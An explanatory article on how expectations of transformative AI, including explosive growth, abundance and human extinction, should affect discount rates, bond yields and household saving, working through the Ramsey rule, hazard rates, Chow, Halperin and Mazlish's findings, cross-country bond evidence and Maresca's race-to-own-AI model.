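# Discounting, asset prices and investment under expectations of transformative AI

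## Why is money later worth less than money now?

Asset pricing is the study, within economics, of what claims on future payments are worth today. Such claims include government bonds, company shares and pensions. The price people will pay for one depends on how much they expect it to pay out and how much they expect to need the money then. Someone who expects to be far richer in thirty years, or who doubts that they will be alive, has less reason to give up spending today in return for a payment then.

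Transformative AI would affect both. The term means AI that changes the economy or human prospects at least as much as the industrial revolution did, following an informal definition by the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky. Economists have begun to work out how the prospect of such AI should affect interest rates and share prices. They also use published prices to infer what future investors seem to expect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argued that expecting either very fast growth or human extinction should raise interest rates. Other economists have since built models in which AI lowers them. Both sides use the same few tools, most of which are decades old.

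### Present value

Suppose a borrower promises $100 in thirty years, and a perfectly safe account pays 2% a year. Then $55.21 in the account today will grow to $100 by the same date, so nobody should pay more than $55.21 for the promise. That sum is the promise's present value. The 2% is the discount rate, the annual rate that converts a future payment into its value today:

present value = payment / (1 + r)^t

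Here r is the discount rate and t the number of years. The table shows what $100 is worth today at three rates.

| Discount rate | Due in 1 year | Due in 10 years | Due in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $98.04 | $82.03 | $55.21 |
| 5% | $95.24 | $61.39 | $23.14 |
| 31% | $76.34 | $6.72 | $0.03 |

Raising the discount rate from 2% to 5% lowers the present value of a payment due in one year by less than $3. It more than halves the present value of a payment due in thirty years, because the rate compounds. The 31% row uses roughly the interest rate that the simplest theory implies for an economy growing by 30% a year.

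A nominal interest rate measures growth in dollars, while a real interest rate measures growth in what those dollars will buy. If a bond pays 4.5% and people expect 2.5% inflation, the real rate is about 2%. The real rate is what matters when choosing between consumption now and consumption later. Nobody observes expected inflation directly, so it has to be estimated. Chow and colleagues give the example of September 2023, when US consumer prices had risen 3.7% over the previous year but professional forecasters expected 2.7% for the year ahead. Using the past figure as the forecast would have put the real rate one percentage point too low. Bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices avoid most of this problem. The US Treasury has sold them since 1997 as TIPS, and their yields are close to real rates, though somewhat distorted because they are harder to trade than ordinary Treasury bonds.

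The discount rate, r, depends on how it is chosen and on market conditions. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), which the UK Treasury commissioned, collects the rates that governments use to judge public projects. New Zealand's guidance contains a rate of 8%, which reflects private returns, and one of 2%, which reflects society's own preferences. $100 due in thirty years is worth about $10 now at 8% and $55 at 2%. On 31 March 2026, real yields on UK government bonds ranged from −0.48% at two and a half years to 2.17% at twenty-five. They were negative for an extended period in the 2010s and early 2020s, so a pound of future purchasing power cost more than a pound at the time. Freeman and Groom attribute much of that to central-bank bond buying and pension regulation, more than to pessimism about growth. The UK government has since cut its headline rate for public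 projects from 3.5% to 3% (University of York, 2026), which raises the present value of £100 due in thirty years from about £36 to £41.

### The Ramsey rule

What moves the rate? The usual starting point is an equation from the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey, who was asking in 1928 how much a nation ought to save:

r = ρ + g/σ

ρ (rho) is pure time preference, the rate at which people discount future well-being merely because it is later. Ramsey thought a society should set it at zero. Freeman and Groom recommend 0.5% for the UK. Experiments in which individuals choose between small sums now and later can produce annual rates of around 30%, but those choices involve people's own money over days or months, and Freeman and Groom reject them as a guide to policy over decades. The chance that nobody will be alive in the future enters the equation in the same place as pure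 time preference.

In the equation, g is the expected growth in consumption per person. It matters because marginal utility, the extra well-being from one more unit of consumption, normally falls as people get richer. If the economy grows, people will be richer later, so an extra hundred dollars will add less to their well-being then than it would now.

How much less it means depends on σ (sigma), the elasticity of intertemporal substitution. Rearranging the equation gives g = σ(r − ρ), so σ is the number of percentage points by which people would raise their planned consumption growth if the interest rate rose by one point. People with a low σ want smooth consumption over time and need a large reward to accept a steep path.

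The equation comes from a trade in which a lender gives up one unit of consumption today and receives 1 + r units next year. If the well-being gained next year, discounted for impatience, exceeds the well-being lost today, the person should lend more; if it falls short, they should borrow. The market rate settles where neither move helps. With σ = 1, marginal utility is inversely proportional to consumption, so someone who will be 30% richer next year gets only 1/1.3, or 77%, as much well-being from an extra unit then as from one today. They need 30% more back to break even, plus 1% or so for impatience. Chow and colleagues arrive at 31% this way. With 1% growth, the same settings give a real rate of 2%, about what rich countries pay.

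The effect has the same direction for any positive σ, but its size depends on σ. Chow and colleagues put the usual range for σ at 0.2 to 2. With ρ at 1%, raising σ from 0.2 to 2 lowers the rate from 6% to 1.5% when growth is 1%, and from 151% to 16% when growth is 30%. (The equation is exact only for continuous compounding. The error is negligible at today's rates, but the figures for 30% growth are rough.) A forecast of interest rates under very fast growth therefore depends largely on the value assumed for σ, and the only evidence about σ comes from periods of slow growth.

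Freeman and Groom apply the rule in their work for the Treasury, writing μ for 1/σ. The old UK settings were 0.5% for pure time preference, a μ of 1 and growth of 2%, which gave 2.5%. A further 1% for catastrophes and other risks brought the total to 3.5%. Freeman and Groom lowered expected growth to 1.5% but raised μ to 1.25, so the growth term fell only from 2% to 1.875%. Most of the reduction came from a new deduction of half a percentage point for possible rare disasters. The resulting safe rate was 1.875%, which they rounded up to 2% after comparing it with bond yields, a survey and foreign practice. Adding 1% for the risk of the average project gives 3%.

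### Uncertainty and risk aversion

Why should the possibility of disaster lower a safe interest rate? Let consumption be 100 today and either 150 or 50 next year, with equal odds. Expected growth is zero. With σ = 1, an extra unit next year is worth two thirds as much as a unit today in the good case and twice as much in the bad case, and the average is 1.33. A guaranteed unit next year is therefore worth more than a unit now, and a perfectly patient person would accept an interest rate as low as −25% to have it. Economists call this precautionary saving. When growth follows a bell curve, it adds one term to the rule:

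r = ρ + g/σ − Var/(2σ²)

Var is the variance of consumption growth, the square of its standard deviation. In ordinary times the Var term is tiny. If growth has a standard deviation of two percentage points, then with σ = 1 the term lowers the interest rate by 0.02 percentage points. (Freeman and Groom's half point is much larger because rare disasters do not follow a bell curve.) But the term grows with the square of the standard deviation, so a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points is enough to cancel one point of extra expected growth. Someone unsure whether AI will bring a boom or ruin might well be that uncertain about growth. News about AI can therefore raise expected growth and lower the interest rate at the same time. In the equation, ρ reflects impatience and doubts about survival, g reflects expected prosperity, and Var reflects uncertainty about that prosperity.

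The square on σ comes from the convenient assumption, in the standard formula for well-being, that a single number measures both how much people dislike uneven consumption over time and how much they dislike uncertain consumption. The second dislike is called risk aversion. It is the strength of people's preference for a certain outcome over an uncertain one with the same average, and in the standard formula it equals 1/σ. A person with risk aversion of 1 would accept a certain 87 in place of the gamble between 150 and 50, and a person with risk aversion of 2 would accept 75. There is no good reason why tastes about time and risk should match, and many finance models let them differ. Chow and colleagues note that σ still determines the link between growth and interest rates in those models.

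### One formula for every asset

The Ramsey rule prices safe payments only. Shares, houses and risky loans need something more general, and Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, start from the standard version:

price = E[M × payoff]

E stands for the average over all possible futures, each weighted by its probability. M is the stochastic discount factor, the value today of one unit of consumption in a given future state. It is called stochastic because it differs from one future to another. Under the assumptions behind the Ramsey rule, M is marginal utility in that future divided by marginal utility today, reduced a little for impatience. M is therefore higher in futures where consumption is scarcer. It is zero in futures where money is useless because everyone is dead or nobody lacks anything.

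Suppose a boom, in which M is 0.8, and a slump, in which M is 1.1, are equally likely. A safe bond that pays $1 in either case costs $0.95, the average of the two values of M, and yields 5.3%. A share that pays $1.40 in the boom and $0.60 in the slump also pays $1 on average, but it costs only $0.89 because it pays more in the boom, when an extra dollar is worth less. Its expected return is 12.4%, and the equity premium is the difference between this and the bond's yield, about seven percentage points.

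Suppose investors now learn that the boom will be bigger than they thought. The share will pay $1.60 in the boom, and because everyone will be richer, M in the boom falls to 0.7. The share still costs $0.89, since 0.7 × 1.60 equals 0.8 × 1.40, but the bond drops to $0.90 and its yield more than doubles, to 11.1%. Someone who watched only the share price would miss the change. Andrews and Farboodi study bonds because a safe bond's payoff is fixed, so its price is the average of M, while a share's price also depends on profits.

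Bond traders usually quote yields. For a bond that makes a single payment of $1 in h years, the zero-coupon yield is price^(−1/h) − 1, which is the present-value formula solved for the rate. The yield falls when the average M rises.

The formula doesn't specify whose marginal utility M reflects. The Ramsey rule treats the economy as one representative person who consumes the average amount. If AI makes some people richer and others poorer, average consumption may not match that of anyone who buys bonds.

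### The AI scenarios

Forecasts of AI's effect on the economy differ by a factor of a hundred or more. The lowest forecasts treat AI as ordinary progress, about as important as earlier useful technologies. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's view that AI will add less than 2% to US output over ten years. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) uses a Goldman Sachs estimate of 7% over a decade as its case of widespread adoption. These figures imply less than 0.2 and about 0.7 percentage points of extra annual growth. Under the Ramsey rule with σ = 1, the interest rate would change by the same amounts, which would be hard to distinguish from other influences on bond prices.

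Explosive growth conventionally means growth of 30% a year or more, ten times the roughly 3% a year at which world output has grown since 1900. At 30%, output would double in under three years instead of about twenty-three. The threshold also fits a historical pattern described in Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021). On the available estimates, which are very uncertain for early periods, annual growth first passed 0.03% around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900, so 30% would be the next tenfold increase. Davidson's companion post, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), illustrates the pace with the electrification of Britain and the United States, which took from 1880 to 1950 and would have taken seven years at ten times the speed. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) tightens the definition by requiring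 output to exceed 130% of its highest previous level, which rules out a quick rebound after a crash.

These thresholds refer to total output, while the g in the Ramsey rule is the growth rate of consumption per person. The two could diverge for years if most of the output from an AI boom went into data centres and power stations, and interest rates would then follow consumption.

Displacement is a shift of income from existing workers and shareholders to the owners of new technology. It can happen during fast growth, but most people do not share in that growth, and those who fear they won't may save more, which would lower interest rates. In a model described in an abstract posted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero.

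In the extinction scenario, AI kills everyone, but economic growth may look unremarkable until then. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects growth of about 5% a year until the end. Belief in this scenario therefore enters the Ramsey rule through ρ and need not affect growth forecasts.

Investors can give some probability to each scenario, and the pricing formula then averages M across them. Suppose they put a 90% chance on a world in which the thirty-year rate would be 2% and a 10% chance on thirty years of explosive growth, in which it would be 31%. A bond paying $100 in thirty years would be worth $55.21 in the first world and three cents in the second, so it sells for the probability-weighted average, $49.69. Its yield is 2.36%, well below the 4.9% weighted average of the two rates. The 10% chance of explosive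 growth therefore raises the thirty-year rate by only about a third of a percentage point.

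## How does the chance of extinction or abundance change the value of saving?

A 10% chance of explosive growth lowered the price of the thirty-year bond in the last example from $55.21 to $49.69. A 10% chance that everyone will be dead by the time it matures lowers it to the same price. After explosive growth the lender will be so rich that $100 hardly matters, and after extinction there will be no lender, so in both cases the price depends almost entirely on the other 90% of outcomes.

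### The hazard rate

The hazard rate, h, is the probability per year that an event such as extinction happens if it has not happened yet. If h is constant, the chance of getting through t years is (1 − h)^t. A future payment has value only if somebody is alive to spend it, so its present value becomes:

present value = payment × (1 − h)^t / (1 + r)^t

Each year of waiting divides the value by (1 + r)/(1 − h), which is close to 1 + r + h when both rates are small. A constant hazard therefore adds about h to the discount rate, as extra impatience would.

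Chow, Halperin and Mazlish illustrated this with an extreme case in a January 2023 blog post, an earlier version of their paper. Suppose humanity has a 50% chance of dying out next year, and incomes will otherwise stay the same. Someone who borrows $10 at zero interest repays only $5 on average, because half the time nobody will be left to repay. Everyone wants to borrow and nobody wants to lend until the interest rate reaches 100%, which brings the average repayment back to $10.

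The table applies the formula to smaller risks, using a 2% interest rate in a world without them.

| Risk of extinction | Chance of surviving 30 years | Price of $100 due in 30 years | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | $55.21 | 2.00% |
| 1% a year | 74% | $40.84 | 3.03% |
| A single 10% risk | 90% | $49.69 | 2.36% |

The single 10% risk adds only about 0.35 percentage points a year because the calculation spreads it over three decades. For shorter bonds, the effect depends on when the risk falls. If all of it falls in year five, the price of a three-year bond doesn't change, but the ten-year yield rises by about 1.1 percentage points.

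Chow and colleagues found that a higher risk of extinction also raises the real interest rate in models where people cannot insure their incomes, models with overlapping generations, and models that separate tastes about time from tastes about risk. But the risk of a catastrophe that left survivors in poverty would give people a reason to save more, and could lower the rate.

### One person's death and everyone's

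Economists studied how the risk of death affects a person's saving long before anyone applied the same reasoning to AI. The chance of dying makes people discount future consumption more heavily, but Yaari (1965) showed in *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer* that insurance can cancel this effect.

This insurance is an annuity, which pays an income for as long as the buyer lives. Suppose 100 elderly people each put $100 into a pool that earns 2%, and two of them die during the year. The 98 survivors share $10,200, or $104.08 each, so they earn about 4%. The extra return offsets the extra impatience caused by the risk of death, so that risk no longer discourages saving. Reichling and Smetters (2015), in *Optimal Annuitization with Stochastic Mortality and Correlated Medical Costs*, describe the conventional view since Yaari that people who don't want to leave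 a bequest should put all their investments into annuities. But in their own model, bad health can shorten a person's life, which lowers the value of the remaining annuity payments just as medical bills arrive. They find that most households should not own annuities.

People who expect to die soon also have more reason to save if they have heirs. A parent with five years to live may keep saving because the money will still be useful to their children.

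Neither annuities nor bequests preserve the value of saving against extinction. An insurer can pay surviving customers extra only from the money left by those who died, but with extinction either everyone dies or everyone lives. Any heirs would die too. A 1% annual risk of extinction should therefore discourage saving more than a 1% rise in one person's own risk of death. It should also move market interest rates, because extinction threatens every lender at once, while a single person who expects to die soon can borrow from people who don't, at a rate that hardly changes.

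### Abundance

Elon Musk said in January 2026 that people should not worry about retirement, because he expects AI to bring abundance. Pujol (2026), in *Je n'épargne pas pour ma retraite* ("I don't save for my retirement"), contrasts Musk's view with that of an AI researcher who has stopped saving because he expects extinction. In the pricing formula, the stochastic discount factor, M, is zero under both beliefs.

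Very fast growth alone would not reduce M to zero, which would happen only if people ran out of things to want. After thirty years of 30% growth, people would consume about 2,600 times as much as they do now. An extra dollar would then add about 1/2,600 as much to well-being as it does today if σ = 1, and about 1/50 as much if σ = 2.

The 2023 post contains a model that shows how similar the two extremes look to a bond investor. Each year brings some chance of transformative AI, starting at 2% and rising to 4%, and its arrival either kills everyone or raises growth permanently to 30%. Chow and colleagues calculated a thirty-year real interest rate of 5.8% if the AI is certain to be safe and 6.3% if it is certain to be lethal. An observer who knew only the interest rate could hardly tell which outcome investors expected. (Share prices would differ more, since extinction would end all profits.)

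Abundance might not make money worthless, because AI might also create new things to buy. If it produced a treatment that added decades to people's lives, even a very rich person might badly want another dollar. Chow and colleagues cite work by the economist Philip Trammell showing that new goods can keep marginal utility high forever, even as consumption grows without limit. People may also care about how they compare with others. If well-being depended entirely on the gap between a person's consumption and the average, a boom that raised everyone's consumption equally would leave the value of an extra dollar unchanged. In either case, the prospect of a boom would give nobody a reason to save less, but the prospect of extinction still would.

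Abundance might also be unequal. Suppose someone sees a 90% chance that AI will give them everything they want, in which case M is zero, and a 10% chance that it will take their job and leave them with a tenth of what they consume today. With σ = 1 and no impatience, M in the bad case is 10. The average of M is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1, so saving is as worthwhile as it would be if they expected no change, despite the 90% chance that it will turn out to be pointless. Because M is zero in the good case, the value of saving depends entirely on how bad the bad case is. If the bad case would leave them with half of today's consumption, the average falls to 0.2 and saving looks much less attractive.

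Chow and colleagues reply that inequality should not be given too much weight. Asset prices reflect investors' preferences roughly in proportion to their wealth, so the people who expect to become very rich would influence prices most. They also doubt that an economy could grow by 30% a year without most people benefiting. Both points concern the market interest rate, but someone who fears being left out still has good reason to save.

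### Do people who expect to die save less?

The best evidence comes from changes in people's own life expectancy. Chow and colleagues review two studies from Malawi. Baranov and Kohler (2018) studied a new AIDS therapy that reached different places at different times. Where it raised life expectancy, people saved more and spent more on education. In an experiment, Ciancio and colleagues (2020) gave accurate information to people who were too pessimistic about their chances of survival. Those people then invested more in farming and livestock.

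A third study in the review concerns Huntington's disease, an inherited illness that reduces life expectancy to around 60. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013) found that people who learned early that they carried the gene were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. This is weaker evidence about saving than the Malawian results, which concern savings and livestock. Heirs can inherit those but not a degree, so a person who expects to die early might sensibly skip college and still save.

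In the United States, people's beliefs about death are also correlated with their saving. For *YOLO*, Heimer, Myrseth and Schoenle (2019) asked about 4,500 people for the probability that they would live at least another one, two, five or ten years. The young underestimated their chances of survival, while the old overestimated theirs. An earlier draft reported that the average 28-year-old woman expected to live to 84, two years less than official life tables implied.

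Heimer and colleagues put the survey beliefs into a standard model of lifetime saving. Simulated savers with these beliefs reached retirement with about 26% less than those who knew the true odds. That figure depends on the model, but pessimists in the survey were also more likely to save nothing in a typical month, or to rely heavily on credit cards, even after the researchers controlled for income, education, financial literacy and attitudes to risk. The link was at least as strong as the one between saving and financial literacy. The researchers are cautious about calling it causal, since some unmeasured trait could make people both pessimistic and careless with money.

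Fear of nuclear war comes closer to fear of extinction, because the danger is shared. At the end of 1983, 52% of Americans told Gallup that a world war within ten years was at least as likely as not. By 1989 the figure was 29%. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod, 1992) analysed telephone surveys from April and October 1990, with 431 respondents. People who thought nuclear war more likely were less likely to be saving, even after controls for many demographic, economic and psychological differences.

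The same pattern appears over time. Russett and colleagues (1994), in *Did Americans' Expectations of Nuclear War Reduce Their Savings?*, compared US saving with opinion polls and with a measure of expert fears from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Expectations of war significantly lowered saving in much of the period from 1948 to 1993. Slemrod had also found, in a comparison of 19 rich countries in the 1980s, that saving tended to be lower where fear of nuclear war was greater. (The 2023 paper by Chow and colleagues reports the American results with the opposite sign. This seems to be a slip, since their earlier post describes them correctly.)

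These studies are suggestive, but they don't isolate the effect of the hazard rate. The nineteen countries differ in many ways besides their fear of war. Many people would also probably survive a nuclear war but lose their savings. That risk gives even someone confident of surviving a reason to spend now, while the risk of poverty afterwards is a reason to save more. The nuclear studies measure the net effect of all these motives. Chow and colleagues searched the literature for evidence that extinction risk affects interest rates and found essentially none.

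There is even less evidence about AI and saving. The researcher in Pujol's article is Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reports that he stopped paying into his retirement account about ten years ago. Soares thinks there is a more than 50% chance that humanity has less than a decade left.

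Surveys in 2026 found that many people worried about AI and retirement, but mostly for reasons other than extinction or abundance. In a survey by the pension provider TIAA, 51% of Generation Z feared that AI would reduce their retirement savings (Fore, 2026, *Just a few years into working, Gen Z is already the most anxious generation*). A survey by Thrivent, a financial services company, found younger Americans especially afraid that AI would take their jobs and with them the chance to retire (Cohen, 2026, *Younger Americans fear AI's retirement impact, Thrivent finds*). People who fear losing their wages have a reason to save more. No survey or savings data from 2025 or 2026 appear to show people in general cutting their pension contributions because they expect extinction or abundance.

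### Saving for the futures in which one survives

Some people who take extinction seriously think it should not affect saving. In *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?*, Annapurna (2026) put that question to readers of LessWrong, a forum where many people expect advanced AI soon. Neither of the first two people to reply had stopped. One argued that people should respond to the prospect of a "permanent underclass" by trying to stay out of it, not by saving less. The other wrote that someone with an 80% chance of dying within two years still needs a plan for the remaining 20%.

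Card players call this "playing to your outs." A player who will lose unless one particular card comes next should play as if it will come, because their choices don't matter otherwise. If savers reasoned this way, the risk of extinction would not affect saving or interest rates.

The argument is right that savings matter only in the futures where people survive, but it omits the consumption that people give up to save. They would have enjoyed that consumption whatever happened later. The card player, by contrast, gives up nothing by assuming that the right card will come.

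Suppose a 40-year-old earns $80,000 a year, will retire at 65 and will die at 80. For simplicity, the interest rate is zero, σ is 1 and the person is perfectly patient. With no risk of extinction, they spend $50,000 a year for life and save $30,000 a year until they retire. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that everyone will die in exactly ten years, which is close to Soares's view. The best plan is to spend the full $80,000 a year for those ten years and save nothing. If the world survives, they must then live on $40,000 a year, half as much as before, and save the rest of their salary until 65. Despite that drop in spending, stopping retirement contributions altogether can be reasonable at odds like these.

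The result is sensitive to σ. Someone with a σ of 0.2, who strongly dislikes uneven consumption, would still save nearly $25,000 a year during the dangerous decade. Even with σ = 1, a person who ignored the risk and kept spending $50,000 a year would lose the equivalent of only about 5% of their consumption. Many people might not change their plans to avoid that loss, especially if they were unsure of the odds.

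Interest rates can still change a lot when saving changes little. If s is the chance of surviving and r the interest rate over the period, the best ratio of later to earlier annual consumption is (s × (1 + r))^σ. When s falls from 1 to 0.5, doubling 1 + r restores the original ratio, whatever the value of σ. People with a low σ respond weakly to the danger, but they respond just as weakly to the interest rate, so they need the same rise as people with a high σ to keep saving as before.

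All of this assumes that somebody acts on the risk, since interest rates would not move if nobody took it into account. Rates could still rise if households ignored the risk, provided that professional investors foresaw it and traded on it.

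## Why would expected fast growth raise interest rates?

Like the prospect of extinction, the prospect of fast growth gives people a reason to spend more now and save less. Chow and colleagues base their prediction of higher interest rates on this motive. Suppose someone earns $50,000 this year and will earn $65,000 next year because the whole economy is growing by 30%. Suppose also that only these two years matter, σ is 1 and pure time preference is 1%. At an interest rate of 2%, this person would want to borrow about $7,100. But everyone else's income is rising too, so nobody wants to lend. The interest rate has to rise until people are content to spend what they earn, which happens at about 31%, the rate given by the Ramsey rule.

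Most people would respond to expected fast growth by saving less, not by taking out loans. They would buy fewer bonds or sell the ones they have, so bond prices would fall and yields would rise. This could happen long before the boom, because the owner of a thirty-year bond may already be rich by the time it matures.

### A chance of explosive growth

The 31% figure assumes that everyone knows explosive growth is about to begin. Suppose instead that the economy grows by 1% a year for ten years. After that, growth jumps to 30% a year with probability p, and otherwise stays at 1%. If there is no boom, a bond paying $100 in thirty years is worth $55.21 today. If there is one, the bond is worth only $0.37, after ten years of discounting at 2% and twenty at 31%. Its price is the average:

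price = (1 − p) × $55.21 + p × $0.37

| Chance of explosive growth | Price of the bond | Yield | Average of the yields in the two cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $55.21 | 2.00% | 2.00% |
| 10% | $49.72 | 2.36% | 3.85% |
| 25% | $41.50 | 2.98% | 6.63% |
| 50% | $27.79 | 4.36% | 11.26% |
| 90% | $5.85 | 9.92% | 18.67% |

The yields are again far below the averages in the last column. Even a 50% chance of explosive growth raises the thirty-year yield by less than two and a half percentage points. Because $0.37 is close to nothing, the price is roughly (1 − p) × $55.21, and converting that into an annual yield gives:

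extra yield ≈ −ln(1 − p) / 30

The thirty-year yield would be 0.35 percentage points above normal if p is 10%, and 2.3 points above if p is 50%. Conversely, a yield one point above normal would imply that p is about 26%, if nothing else had changed.

The yield depends much less on the size of the boom than on its probability. If growth jumped to 100% a year instead of 30%, the bond could lose at most another $0.37 in the boom. A 50% chance of growth rising to only 10% a year would still put the yield at 3.8%.

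Martin Weitzman published the general result in a 1998 paper on valuing benefits in the far future. If the right discount rate is uncertain, one should average the present values that the possible rates produce. The further away the payment, the closer the rate implied by that average comes to the lowest of the possible rates. In the example with p at 10%, investors today would agree to a rate of 4.3% on a loan running from year 10 to year 11, which is close to the 4.9% weighted average of 2% and 31%. For a loan running from year 29 to year 30, the rate would be 2.02%, because by then the price depends almost entirely on the slow-growth case.

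This result holds only if the uncertainty is about a lasting change in growth. If there were instead an independent 10% chance of 30% growth in each year, the yield would be 4.3% at every maturity.

In the 2023 model by Chow and colleagues, transformative AI can arrive in any year. A 10% chance that it arrives by 2043 raises the thirty-year interest rate by about 0.5 percentage points, a 20% chance by 1.1 points, and a 45% chance by about 3 points, assuming a 15% chance that the AI is lethal. These effects are larger than those in the table because AI could also arrive in the decade after 2043. In the 45% case, the probability of arrival over the full thirty years is about 63%, for which the formula gives 3.4 points. This is slightly too high because, if AI arrives late, incomes have little time to grow before the bond matures.

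As with extinction, a constant annual probability adds roughly the hazard rate to the yield. A 50% chance of transformative AI within five years, with the same annual probability afterwards, means a hazard rate of about 13% a year. Chow and colleagues found that this would raise the thirty-year rate by 13 percentage points. Spreading the 50% chance over ten years halves both numbers. The possibility of bad times weakens the effect. When they added a 20% chance that the economy would stop growing by 2053, the 3-point increase in the 45% case shrank to 2.1 points.

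### Growth and interest rates across countries

If the theory is right, real interest rates should be higher when people expect faster growth. Chow and colleagues tested this with inflation-linked bonds from 14 countries and ordinary government bonds from a larger group. For the ordinary bonds, they subtracted ten-year inflation forecasts from the yields. These forecasts came from Consensus Economics, a firm that surveys professional forecasters on 89 countries. The same surveys supplied the growth forecasts. Chow and colleagues also deducted an estimate of government default risk.

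The table shows how many percentage points the ten-year real rate rose, on average, for each extra point of expected growth.

| Comparison | Inflation-linked bonds, consumption growth | Inflation-linked bonds, GDP growth | Ordinary bonds, consumption growth | Ordinary bonds, GDP growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Changes between surveys | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
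| Changes over two years | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Changes over five years | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

All sixteen coefficients are positive, and fifteen are statistically significant at the 5% level. Chow and colleagues trust the changes more than the levels because their estimates of default risk are imprecise. The coefficients for changes average 0.53.

In the Ramsey rule, this coefficient is 1/σ, so 0.53 implies a σ of about 1.9. Growth of 30% would then mean a real rate of about 17% instead of 31%. But that extrapolates a long way from ordinary forecasts. To keep crises from distorting the results, Chow and colleagues left out cases in which expected GDP growth changed by more than half a percentage point between surveys. The main results therefore say nothing directly about large, sudden revisions, which are what news of transformative AI might cause. (The coefficients kept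 their signs when those cases went back in, and most remained significant.)

Expected growth also explains little of the movement in interest rates. It accounts for between 1% and 10% of the variation in their changes, and at most 27% of the variation in their levels. Other influences on bond yields could therefore easily hide the effect of a modest rise in expected growth.

These comparisons also do not prove that growth expectations cause the changes in interest rates. The 2023 paper proposed testing this with news of valuable patents, which should raise expected growth without otherwise affecting interest rates, but the test was unfinished. According to Andrews and Farboodi, the June 2026 version of the paper finds that medium-term real rates are positively correlated with both expected and realised growth.

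Andrews and Farboodi also list five earlier studies, published between 2013 and 2024, that found a modest or even negative link between growth and real interest rates. Those studies used shorter-term interest rates, other measures of inflation, or both. Short-term rates are a problem because central banks raise them to slow the economy, which can make high rates coincide with low growth. Inflation is a problem because most studies estimate expected inflation from past inflation. Historical interest rates also include compensation for default risk. One long series shows real rates jumping during the Napoleonic Wars, when lenders probably feared that governments would not repay them.

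These are good reasons to prefer the newer data. But inflation-linked bonds have existed for only a few decades in most countries, and over that time populations aged and retirements lengthened, both of which also affect interest rates. The evidence that higher expected growth raises interest rates is much stronger than the evidence for how much it raises them.

### The demand for capital

Borrowers also affect interest rates, because AI needs chips, data centres and power stations, and companies will pay more for funds if they expect a high return. The economist Tyler Cowen predicted in a March 2024 column that this demand for funds would raise real interest rates for decades. He compares the arrival of human-level AI to billions of new workers joining the economy at once, and thinks it could raise investment by 5% of US GDP or more. Saving would probably not keep up at first, since ageing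 societies are spending their wealth. Rates would fall again once AI had made people rich enough to save more.

In standard growth models, the interest rate equals what an extra unit of capital produces, minus depreciation:

r = α × (output / capital) − δ

Here α is the share of income that goes to capital owners and δ is the depreciation rate. With the common values α = 0.36 and δ = 2.5%, an interest rate of 3% means the first term is 5.5%. If AI doubled output while the capital stock stayed the same, that term would rise to 11% and the interest rate to 8.5%. Companies would then build more capital, which would gradually bring the rate down.

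This effect should not be added to the one in the Ramsey rule, because both equations describe the same interest rate. The capital equation gives the rate borrowers are willing to pay, and the Ramsey rule gives the rate savers require. An investment boom brings these two rates together by diverting resources from consumption. If people consume less now to build data centres and consume more later, their consumption grows faster, so they require a higher interest rate.

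The investment boom has already begun. A 2026 Reuters column cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI capital spending will total $7.6 trillion over five years. It also reports rising estimates of the natural rate, the real short-term interest rate expected once temporary disturbances have passed. But AI competes with other uses of funds. *How is AI influencing interest rates* (Horwich, 2026), an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, finds that data-centre investment is pushing rates up but weaker housing investment is offsetting this for now.

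Good news about technology can even reduce investment for a while. A company that expects much better chips next year may postpone building a data centre that it cannot easily convert. Andrews and Farboodi cite a 2007 model by the economist Raj Chetty in which such delays lower interest rates.

### The race to own AI

People might also save to own a larger share of the AI economy. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models a world in which AI eventually takes over all human work and raises productivity growth to 30% a year. The wages people used to earn then go to whoever controls the AI. Maresca assumes each household's share of the AI's labour depends on how much capital it owns when AI arrives. In the baseline case, a household with 10% more capital than another gets 10% more of that labour.

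An extra unit of capital therefore earns the usual return plus a premium:

premium = chance that AI arrives × (λ / capital per household) × value of all future AI wages

λ (lambda) measures how strongly a household's share depends on its wealth, and equals 1 in the baseline. The premium can be large even if AI is unlikely to arrive in any particular year, because the prize is a permanent share of the wages.

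Bonds do not earn this premium, so people will hold them only if they pay a high interest rate. With AI arrival dates based on forecasts by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, the race raises the one-year interest rate from 3.05% to 9.85%. With dates based on Metaculus, a forecasting website whose users expected AI sooner, the rate rises from 3.07% to 16.34%. The thirty-year rate exceeds 12% in both cases, compared with 7.2% and 5.7% without the race. Making AI ownership more sensitive to wealth raises rates only a little further. When λ, which measures this sensitivity, is 4, the one-year rate in the Metaculus case is 18.5%.

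Unlike in the Ramsey argument, interest rates rise in this model while people save more. At first, households save about 80% of output, and the extra capital lowers the ordinary return on capital. Because everyone saves at the same rate, nobody ends up with a larger share of AI, and all would be better off if they could agree to save less. Maresca calls the 80% figure extreme and expects real-world obstacles to make the saving response smaller.

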